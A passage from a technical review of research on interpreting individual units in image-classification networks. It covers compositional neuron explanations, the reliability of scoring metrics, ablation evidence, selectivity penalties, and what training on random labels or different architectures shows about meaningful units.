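Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people to judge the ten images in each object class that activated each unit most strongly. On average, 7% of units responded systematically to a part and about 10% to something else, such as a colour or an assembly of several parts. Most showed no consistent theme. These percentages were calculated separately for each object class, so a unit that responds to horse hooves counts for horses but not for bottles. The 7% therefore doesn't contradict the much higher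 shares of nameable units in other studies.

Recognising each class depended mostly on about nine units, and 40% of those units matched a part. The researchers suggest this overlap may explain why people who looked at a few selected pictures got a stronger impression of meaningful parts.

### Names that combine several concepts

Some apparent errors come from a unit's name rather than from the unit itself. If a unit responds to sports fields in general but is named "bullring", every baseball field counts as a false alarm. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found this case in a scene-trained ResNet-18. They extended Network Dissection so that a name can combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

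The program uses a beam search. It first finds the single concepts with the highest IoU, then adds another concept to each of the ten best candidates in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. For the "bullring" unit, IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields.

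Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU across the layer's units from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 random units with their formulas and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. Several meaningful units matched no word in the dataset. For example, the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" described a unit that responds to vertical rails. The researchers made these judgements themselves, and someone else might have judged cradles and buses to be unrelated.

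Longer formulas can also raise IoU by adding concepts that the unit mostly fails to detect. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, and its current formula covers 4,000 pixels, of which 1,200 are active. The IoU is 1,200 / 7,800, or 0.154. If we add "OR car park", where car parks cover a separate 2,000 pixels and the unit is active on only 300 of them, the IoU rises to 1,500 / 9,500, or 0.158. The longer formula fits better overall, but it is a poor guide to the unit's activity on car parks, because the unit misses 85% of their area. When the score is this low, adding almost any concept with a modest overlap improves it.

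### Weaker responses

These formulas still describe only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, group all of a unit's non-zero responses by strength and find the best formula for each group. They recommend reporting other measures alongside IoU, including pixel-level precision (the share of the active area that lies on the named concepts) and recall (the share of the concepts' area that the active area covers).

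*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports averages for 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. It uses formulas of up to three concepts and outlines drawn by people.

| Strength of response | IoU | Active area on named concepts | Concept area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 35% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 28% | 15% |
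| 4 | 0.083 | 23% | 14% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 18% | 14% |

The weakest responses have the highest IoU, but this probably doesn't mean that their meaning is clearest, because weak responses tend to cover large areas, and large areas overlap by chance. If the active area and the named concepts each covered 30% of the images, 30% of the active area would fall on the concepts by chance, giving an IoU of 0.18. The true areas may differ, but IoU values for different ranges can't be compared without knowing them. La Rosa and colleagues describe some activations as "unspecialized".

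The figures for the strongest responses are more worrying, because even a formula with three concepts accounts for only 18% of the active area on average. Either the remaining activity follows things the formula leaves out, or much of it has no simple description in these terms.

### Better vocabulary, better search

One possible reason for the low scores is the fixed list of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model that can outline any concept a user types in. No one has to outline each concept by hand, and users can try narrower or broader terms after seeing the first results. On the same photographs and with the same list of concepts, the average IoU for the strongest responses was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. This small rise may not mean that the names are better, since the model's outlines can contain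 mistakes that happen to match the units' responses.

Another possible reason is that beam search discards most candidates early and can miss a better formula that starts from one of them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU under the usual restrictions on how concepts combine. For each partial formula, the search calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. If the highest possible IoU for one formula is below a value already guaranteed for another, the search drops that formula and all its extensions.

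The ordinary search missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. But where it disagreed with the optimal search, the optimal search raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet, so poor search explains very little of the low scores. The optimal search can become very slow when a unit's best IoU is below 0.04. The paper treats such units as not interpretable, so the old cut-off was still in use in 2026.

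Sometimes the optimal search finds a formula with the same score but a different meaning. For one unit, the ordinary search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such images. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes only flowers in dining rooms, a combination that does occur in the dataset.

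All these formulas need images with outlined concepts, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that they mainly suit convolutional units. CLIP-Dissect (2023) instead uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to estimate how well each word on a list fits each whole photograph. It then favours words that fit the images that activate the unit most strongly, and penalises words that fit most images. Because it doesn't need outlines, it can name units in fully connected layers and use a much longer list of words. But it ignores where in the image a unit is active, so if dogs and lawns always appear together, it can't distinguish a unit that responds to dogs from one that responds to lawns.

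### Scores that can't recognise a wrong name

The methods use such different scores that their results are hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost all of them fit one scheme, in which the score is a function s(a, c), where a is the unit's responses to a set of images and c is whether the named concept is present in them. The methods differ in the function, the images, the source of the labels, and whether they compare pixels or whole images. The researchers advise against scoring a name on the images used to choose it, which matters especially for long formulas.

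One test deletes correct labels, and the other adds false ones. To pass a test, a score must fall for more than 90% of real units and more than 90% of simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows the share of real units for which selected scores fell. Precision and recall have the same meaning in the table as in the text.

| Score | Labels deleted | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
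| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy of the unit as a detector | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
| Difference in mean response | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
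| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Correlation, half the images from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| The score used by CLIP-Dissect | 95.9% | 58.8% | Depends on settings |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image out of a thousand, deleting or adding a few labels barely changes a score that counts all the correct rejections. On simulated units active on more than 10% of images, every score except precision detected the added labels. The results also depend on sampling, since correlation passes on ordinary images but fails when half of them come from the top of the unit's activation range. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses correlation across all images for its human ratings because it passes both tests.

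Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, and a score that passes them can still be unreliable in some respects. Cosine similarity, for example, passes but is very sensitive to a unit's average response.

Maximum informedness is a rescaled form of the balanced accuracy in the table. In the butterfly example with a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, randomly deleting half of the monarch labels lowers informedness only from 0.820 to 0.819. The hit rate stays the same, and the unlabelled monarchs add little to the 72,000 existing false alarms. A high informedness therefore can't show whether "monarch butterfly" is the right name for what the unit responds to or covers only a small part of it. Class selectivity has the same weakness, because a random half of the monarchs has nearly the same mean response as all of them.

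Precision can't rule out a broader name such as "insect". Recall at perfect precision would fall in both tests, but it depends on a single image, the one from outside the class that activates the unit most strongly.

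## Does the network use these units?

A unit that outlines beds accurately might still contribute nothing to the answer "bedroom". Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, note that a highly active unit can even lower the network's output. IoU and the other scores don't measure what later layers do with a unit. Researchers have to change something and see how the output responds to find out whether the network uses the unit.

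### Removing things from the image

In their 2014 study of scene classifiers, Zhou and colleagues used a program to delete objects one at a time from photographs in which people had outlined them. At each step, the program deleted the object whose removal least lowered the correct class's score, and it stopped when the network gave the wrong answer. The simplified image shows roughly the minimum the network needed to recognise the scene.

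| Scene | Objects that survived, with the share of images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

Size alone probably doesn't explain these figures, because walls seldom survived even though they usually fill much of a bedroom photograph. The network's answer therefore depends on the bed. But information about the bed could pass through one unit that detects beds, or through a hundred units that each respond to a fold of cloth or the edge of a mattress.

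### Switching off a unit

Ablation tests the units themselves, by setting a unit's output to zero and measuring how much accuracy falls.

A small drop in accuracy after removing one unit is hard to interpret, because another unit may respond to the same thing. Suppose two units both respond to beds with a value of 4, the score for "bedroom" is their sum, and the next-highest class scores 3. With both units, "bedroom" wins by 8 to 3. With either one removed, it still wins by 4 to 3, and only removing both changes the answer. Testing one unit at a time would make both look useless, although the network can't answer "bedroom" without at least one of them.

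Removing units in groups reduces this problem. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a more systematic remedy, Neuron Shapley, which accounts for interactions between units. A Shapley value averages a unit's effect over the different orders in which one could remove the units. In the example, each bed unit gets half the credit.

Ablation studies also differ in how they measure the damage from removing a unit. Some average accuracy over all classes, while others look at each class separately, so a unit that barely affects the average can still be vital for one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation can't show whether a network had to develop such units to learn its task, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place.

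### Overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units most selective for one class matter most to the network as a whole. They removed units one at a time from three networks and calculated the rank correlation between each unit's class selectivity and the effect of its removal on the test loss. A correlation of 1 would mean that the most selective units were always the most important.

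In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units again did no more damage than removing others. The results were similar when selectivity was replaced with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

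Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that methods built around them, such as activation maximisation, may mislead. They add that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result doesn't directly cover units that detect fur or wheels. The measure may also explain part of the result, since nearly inactive units can score very high on it and removing them is bound to change little.

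They also studied memorisation. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could reach high training accuracy only by memorising, and then removed units in random order. The memorising networks lost their training accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Adding random noise to all the units, which disturbs random directions as well as single units, had a similar effect. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, all trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst.

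Their explanation is that a memorising network uses more of its capacity, so a randomly removed unit is more likely to be one it relies on. A network can therefore depend heavily on its units without having learned anything general, so a unit's importance is not evidence that it has a meaning.

### Accuracy on single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied to this study in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They accepted its finding about overall accuracy but also measured how removing each unit affected accuracy on every class. Their main example is a conv5 unit that responds to beds, in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15.

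A large drop in one class barely changes overall accuracy because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test. Losing 23 points in one class and 15 in another lowers overall accuracy by about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

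Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat. Each class had 200 test images. If a removal changed the answer on 16 of them, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, accuracy on that class would typically move by about 2 points, and the largest drop among 365 such classes would be around 6 points. Chance could produce a moderate drop in some class, but hardly one of 23 or 50 points, or losses that match what the unit's pictures show.

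As a control, the researchers rotated the layer's values at random, set one of the rotated values to zero, and rotated the result back, which erases one random direction instead of one unit. In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed single units. Single units are therefore more specialised than random directions in what they contribute, as well as in what they respond to.

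To measure the effect of removing groups of units, Zhou and colleagues chose a class and repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on it. Averaged over the classes, accuracy fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made a negligible difference. They seem to have picked the units using the same images they tested on, which would inflate the drops a little.

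The more class-selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt the worst-hit class. A unit's best IoU showed the same pattern more weakly, and the researchers infer that units matching a concept well spread their contribution over many classes.

One of their less prominent results is the best evidence that a unit's label is related to what the network uses it for. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU scores for some 1,200 concepts, which of the 365 scene classes would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. They trained it on units from three networks, and it was right for 38.7% of the units in two others, which had started from different random weights. If all classes were equally likely, a guess would be right 0.3% of the time. The baseline is higher if the same few classes are often the most affected, but it would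 have to be very much higher to explain this result.

How much single units matter also depends on the training method. When the researchers trained the network with dropout, switching off a random half of the conv5 units in each training batch, the layer ended up with far fewer nameable units, and removing any one of them did much less damage. The network trained this way was 2% less accurate. Batch normalisation also reduced the damage from removing single units.

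### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues extended this approach in 2020 to the 512 units of the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For a given class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's recognition of that class on the training images, then tested the effect of removing groups of units on separate validation images. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

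| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column is balanced accuracy, so 50% means that the network distinguishes ski resorts from other scenes no better than chance. If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises 28% after losing four units and 7% after losing twenty.

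The last row is more surprising, because the layer still supplied nearly everything needed to identify ski resorts with 492 of its 512 units silent. Answering "ski resort" for every image would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so that can't explain the 77.7%. The damaged network was almost useless for the other scenes.

The ski resort result was typical. On average over the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

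There are too few units for each class to have its own 20, so the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 of the 365 classes. If the overlap were random, two classes would share less than one of their top 20 units on average, which would explain how removing one class's top 20 could severely reduce accuracy on that class but barely change average accuracy. Related classes presumably share more units, so accuracy on other snowy scenes may have fallen more than the average shows.

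Units that were among the four most important for many classes tended to have a higher IoU with their best concept than units that were important for one class or none. This makes sense if concepts such as snow and trees help to recognise many scenes. Barely active units could also explain some of the relationship, since they would neither be important for any class nor match a concept well.

Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in this layer is not spurious. However, they ranked the units by effect, regardless of the name each had been given. The experiment shows that a few units provide most of the evidence for a class, but they name only four of the 20 units for ski resorts.

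Another experiment supports the same conclusion without switching off any units. The researchers altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, although the picture showed none of these. Across 1,000 such images, the units whose activity changed most were the ones most important to the original class and the false one. The alterations were chosen only to change the network's final answer, so the changes in these units are independent evidence that the network uses them.

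### Does a network have to develop selective units?

Leavitt and Morcos tested this by discouraging class selectivity throughout training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (average class selectivity)

The average covers the units in each convolutional layer and then the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate selectivity penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the lowest setting tested.

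The result also applies to units that respond to a group of classes. Six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals, and a unit that responds equally to every animal and never to a vehicle would have a class selectivity of 0.29. The strongly penalised network averaged about 0.01, so very few of its units can have responded this way.

However, a network can lower a unit's selectivity without narrowing the gap between its responses to different classes. Suppose a unit's average response is 10 to the class that activates it most and 2 to the others, so its selectivity is 8/12, or 0.67. If the network adds 40 to all of the unit's responses, the averages become 50 and 42, and selectivity drops to 8/92, or 0.09. The gap is still 8, and the next layer can subtract the 40.

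Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the penalised networks had moved their selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Using a comparison method that ignores any reversible mixing or shifting of the units' values, they found that penalised and ordinary networks still differed. The penalty also lowered the highest selectivity that any weighted combination of units could reach, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. Outside those two layers, it is therefore unlikely that the networks merely moved their selectivity into combinations. Most of the reported object units are in those two layers, so for them the experiment mainly shows that the information needn't be in single units.

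*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) showed that the penalty's effect depends on when it starts. In ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. A strong penalty on the early and middle layers impaired the network if it applied from the start of training, but hardly reduced accuracy if it began after even one pass. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units that remain in those layers after training as vestiges of a phase in which they were needed.

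They also removed units from the finished networks, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did less damage than removing units at random, as in 2018, but in the last group of layers it did more. They never applied their penalty to that group, so whether late selective units are necessary for learning is still largely untested.

### Is zero a fair replacement?

Turning off the units for snow, mountains and trees in an image of a ski slope may give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. Some of the lost accuracy could come from this unfamiliar combination and not from the missing information.

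An alternative to setting a unit's output to zero is to replace it with the unit's average output. Morcos and colleagues found that this did significantly more damage on CIFAR-10 than zeroing, probably because rectified units often output zero anyway, while a steady average response may be rare. The best choice probably depends on the network. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses an average to keep the values within the range that the model normally processes. Activation patching instead copies in values from a different run of the network. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly apply such interventions to vision models.

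In the 2018 controls, removing random units barely hurt the chosen class. This is some evidence that strange inputs were not the main cause of the damage, since they should have hurt the class in the controls too.

Researchers can also retrain the network after removing units, but this tests whether the network can replace the units, not whether it was using them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that retrained networks recovered from most removals. The exception was removing the top 10% of units by weight, which left two ResNets at chance on CIFAR-10 through 20 further passes. A ResNet with 90% of its units should be able to learn CIFAR-10 from scratch, so the removal may have disrupted training itself.

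### Finding the units that matter

Researchers usually name a unit by looking for the images on which it is most active. Melander and colleagues instead looked for units by their effect on the output. A simple version of their measure multiplies a unit's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. A unit with an activation of 5 and a rate of −0.4 contributes −2, while a less active unit with an activation of 1 and a rate of 3 contributes 3. Their standard version averages the rate over several steps.

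They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units in ResNet-50 that contribute together to its output, and for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes they chose the group that followed the class most closely. When they removed the leading units of these groups, the network stopped recognising a class after fewer removals than when they formed the groups from activations. For "black widow", removing 2% of the units in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on the spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Removal worked less well in a vision transformer. A catalogue of units based on activity alone may therefore omit some of the units the network relies on most.

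The units that matter to a class don't have to match the object the class names, either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scored the units most relevant to each of 26 ImageNet classes against valid and spurious concepts, and reports that the network relied on spurious ones across the classes.

### An important unit can still have the wrong name

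Ablation shows what the network loses without a unit, but a wrong name for the unit can explain that loss as well as the right one. Removing the "snow" unit would lower accuracy on ski resorts just as much if the unit responded to any bright, smooth slope. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes and whose removal mostly lowers accuracy on feline classes. Removing a whisker unit would probably produce the same losses.

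The test is stronger when researchers name a unit first and use the name to predict what changing the unit will do. Bau and colleagues did this with a network that generates images of churches. They chose the 20 units whose activity best matched the trees in its images and switched those units off. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 "door" units to be active added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky.

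A unit's name doesn't always predict so well what switching it off will do. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that switching off 23 "Van Gogh" units in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts. With all 14 "dog" units switched off, the model could still draw dogs.

For classifiers, researchers can test a unit's label directly by editing the photograph. *LINE* (2026) used an image generator to erase the labelled object. Two late units of a ResNet-50, labelled "volcano" and "steam train", almost stopped responding when their object was erased. This is better evidence for a label than a row of matching photographs, because the rest of the scene stays much the same. But the generator sometimes failed to erase the object or left visible flaws, which left it unclear whether the label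 or the edited image was at fault.

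## Do the labels produce the meaning, or do the images and the architecture?

Ablation can show that a trained network uses a unit, but not why training produced it. Ideally, researchers would train copies of one architecture on the same photographs, changing only the training signal, and keep an untrained copy to show what the architecture supplies by itself. They would name and score the units of every copy by the same procedure, and repeat the experiment from several random starts. Most published comparisons change the images or the architecture along with the training signal.

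Labels are sufficient if training on them reliably produces meaningful units, and necessary if such units don't appear without them. A dog unit in a label-trained network is evidence that labels are sufficient, but not evidence about whether they are necessary.

### Untrained networks

*Network Dissection* includes an AlexNet with random weights in its list of networks, but its text doesn't discuss how that network scored. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) drew all of AlexNet's filter weights at random and showed the network greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In conv5, an average of 250 out of 43,264 units responded significantly more strongly to faces than to the other pictures. At their significance level of 0.001, chance alone would produce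 at most about 43.

These units also responded more strongly to new faces than to other objects, and less strongly to upside-down faces than to upright ones. Scrambling the faces reduced the response, so the units probably weren't just detecting a local detail such as an eye. In one network, a simple classifier that used only the 465 face-selective units distinguished faces from other pictures about as well as one that used the whole layer.

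However, Baek and colleagues count every position of every filter as a separate unit, while this report counts each filter as one unit. Conv5 has 256 filters with 169 positions each, so their 250 face-selective units amount to about one position per filter. They found no significant difference between filters in the number of such positions, but a filter that detected faces ought to have more than the others. Their criterion also requires only a reliable difference in response, which a unit can show while missing many faces and responding to many other things.

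Units with random weights can be poor detectors. In an earlier control by Le and colleagues, which used a different architecture, the best such unit correctly sorted 67.0% of test images into faces and other things, while answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%.

The effect in untrained networks also covers few categories. With ImageNet photographs, Baek and colleagues found selective units for only 39 of the 1,000 classes, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose images produced similar responses in conv5 tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.585). Random filters may therefore be enough to separate some simple, distinctive shapes, but they don't explain the selective units for most objects.

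The researchers then trained the network on three sets of images. Average face selectivity fell after training on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces. It also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no face class, and rose only when they added face pictures to ImageNet. Those pictures came from the study's own stimuli, so some of the rise may be due to training on similar images. Adding them also changed both the images and presumably the labels, so the effect of a face label is unclear.

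The drop after ordinary ImageNet training is compatible with the face unit that Yosinski and colleagues found in a network trained on the same classes. The drop is in an average over hundreds of face-selective positions, which can fall even if one filter becomes a good face detector.

### Labels without meaning

Training on shuffled labels comes closest to the ideal comparison, because the images and the architecture can stay the same. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that the usual training procedure and settings can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. These labels contain no information about what an image shows, so any useful structure in the network must have another source.

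Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, identified one such source for the first layer. Let x be the pixel values of an image patch, with mean μ, and w the weights of a filter. Two covariance matrices describe how the pixels vary together across patches and how the weights vary together across filters:

Σ_x = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ] and Σ_w = E[w wᵀ]

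The researchers proved that training on random labels aligns the two matrices, which normally means they have the same principal directions. They assumed that the patches follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

A patch of two neighbouring pixels shows why. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. The principal directions are the sum of the pixels, (1, 1), and their difference, (1, −1). Swapping the two pixels leaves the distribution of patches unchanged. The random labels and the starting weights don't favour either pixel, so swapping the trained weights must leave their distribution unchanged too. Both weights therefore have the same variance, and the principal directions of Σ_w are also the sum and the difference. A filter along (1, 1) measures brightness, and a filter along (1,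 −1) responds to an edge. Training on random labels only determines how strongly the filters vary along each direction.

Real image patches don't follow a normal distribution, but Maennel and colleagues found the same alignment in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and real labels. They attribute this to a patch a few pixels wide being nearly independent of the image's label. This is a good reason not to credit the labels for the edge filters in a first layer. However, the alignment describes the filters as a set. It doesn't imply that each filter has a nameable pattern, and the researchers note that the alignment isn't visually obvious in individual filters.

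They also built the filters of three convolutional layers from image statistics alone, then trained the network on real labels. Its test accuracy was 40% after 100 training steps and 56% after 1,000, compared with 31% and 53% from an ordinary random start. Copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels worked equally well, so image statistics seem to account for most of the benefit of training those layers on random labels.

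Later layers are harder to interpret. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG-16 on random labels and then on new images. In some settings, many units in the later layers abruptly stopped responding after the switch, and the network learned more slowly than one trained from scratch, though in other settings it learned faster. The researchers attribute the drop in activity to units that had specialised in the first task, but they didn't test what those units responded to.

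They deliberately avoided data augmentation, which adds shifted, mirrored or otherwise altered copies of each training image. The copies share a label, so even random labels show which copies belong together. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that this information is enough for a network to learn useful features. Only the last few layers memorised the random labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the training image with the most similar values in a layer, performed well above chance on several standard datasets.

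This makes the 2013 pictures harder to interpret, because Zeiler and Fergus also trained on several shifted and mirrored crops of each photograph. Some of the structure in their later layers could have come from the crops rather than the class labels. However, nearest-neighbour accuracy is a property of a whole layer, so it doesn't show that single units in a randomly labelled network match nameable things.

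Correct labels seem to make networks more alike. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) compared networks trained on true and random labels, and summarised the result as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". *Memorization in image classification* (2026) finds that networks trained on the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones. However, networks trained with augmentation fit the random labels in their last layers, so the disagreement could arise entirely there, and units in earlier layers might still be similar.

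### Scenes and objects

Zhou and colleagues (2014) compared two AlexNets, an object network trained on ImageNet and a scene network trained on Places. The architecture was the same, but both the images and the labels differed. To see where the networks diverged, the researchers ran about 200,000 photographs through both, roughly half from ImageNet and half showing scenes, and took the 100 with the highest average activation in each layer. After the second pooling step, ImageNet photographs made up 55% of the top 100 for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In fc7, they made up 78% and 24%. The early layers were therefore similar despite the different labels, as one would expect if they mainly follow image statistics that both datasets share.

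The later layers may differ because of the images or because of the labels. If the images alone determined which object units appear, the most common objects should have the most units. If the labels mattered more, the objects most useful for telling the scene classes apart should have the most. In the scene network, the number of units for an object correlated more strongly with its usefulness (0.84) than with its frequency (0.54).

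This favours the labels, but not decisively. Common objects are often useful too, and the researchers don't report how much usefulness predicts after accounting for frequency. A few large values, such as the 15 units that detected buildings, can also dominate such a correlation. Either explanation would predict the object network's 15 dog units, because dogs are common in both ImageNet's photographs and its labels. A better test would use the same scene photographs with two sets of labels, such as the 205 scene classes and a simple division into indoor and outdoor.

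Fine-tuning lets researchers follow individual units as the task changes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365. Afterwards, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 still had the same name. One unit that had detected white dogs now detected waterfalls, and two other dog units detected horses and cows. When the researchers fine-tuned a scene network on ImageNet, 135 units kept their names, and several others became dog detectors.

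The new concepts usually looked like the old ones. Of the 117 units that changed concept in the network retrained from ImageNet to Places, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. Another 13 moved to a similar type of object, and 8 showed no clear resemblance. Retraining seems to have adapted existing visual patterns more often than it built units from scratch. But the concept assigned to a unit can change during training even when the task stays the same. The study reports no control in which the network continued training on its original dataset, so some of the 117 changes might have happened without the new task.

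### When object units appear

*Network Dissection* also followed the scene-trained AlexNet during its original training. Units that detected objects and parts began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps. Each step used 256 images, so the network had processed about 2.6 million images by then, slightly more than one pass through the dataset of 2.4 million. The standard network trained for 300,000 steps, or about 32 passes.

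Zeiler and Fergus had found that the upper layers of their network developed only after 40 to 50 passes through the training data. The two results need not conflict, because a unit can reach an IoU of 0.04 long before its strongest responses stop changing. The networks and datasets also differed.

Some units matched different concepts at different points in training. In the longer study, one unit already matched snowy mountains after 2,446 steps, about a quarter of a pass through the training data. Two others matched roads before they matched cars and airplanes. Roads presumably appear near cars and aircraft in many photographs, so these units may have detected the background first and the object later. The layer as a whole didn't go through a stage of texture units before object units appeared.

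The timing can't separate the effect of the photographs from that of the labels, and neither can Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of a network during training.

### What the architecture contributes

With the same dataset and labels, different architectures produced different numbers of nameable concepts. *Network Dissection* ranked them, from most to fewest, as ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and the longer study placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained on Places had more of these concepts than networks trained on ImageNet.

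The ranking partly reflects the size of the last convolutional layer, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that counting different concepts might favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first. But this measure penalises a large layer that has several units for the same concept.

They also tripled the number of conv5 units in AlexNet from 256 to 768, removed the fully connected layers, and averaged each conv5 map into a single value. Accuracy fell by about half a point, but the number of different concepts rose considerably. Widening conv5 to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase it further. All these networks were trained on the same scene labels and photographs, so the architecture affects how many concepts get their own unit. The experiment doesn't isolate the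 effect of width, because the researchers also changed the layers above conv5. Adding batch normalisation significantly reduced the number of concepts with the same labels, which is further evidence that labels alone don't determine it.

### Faces without labels

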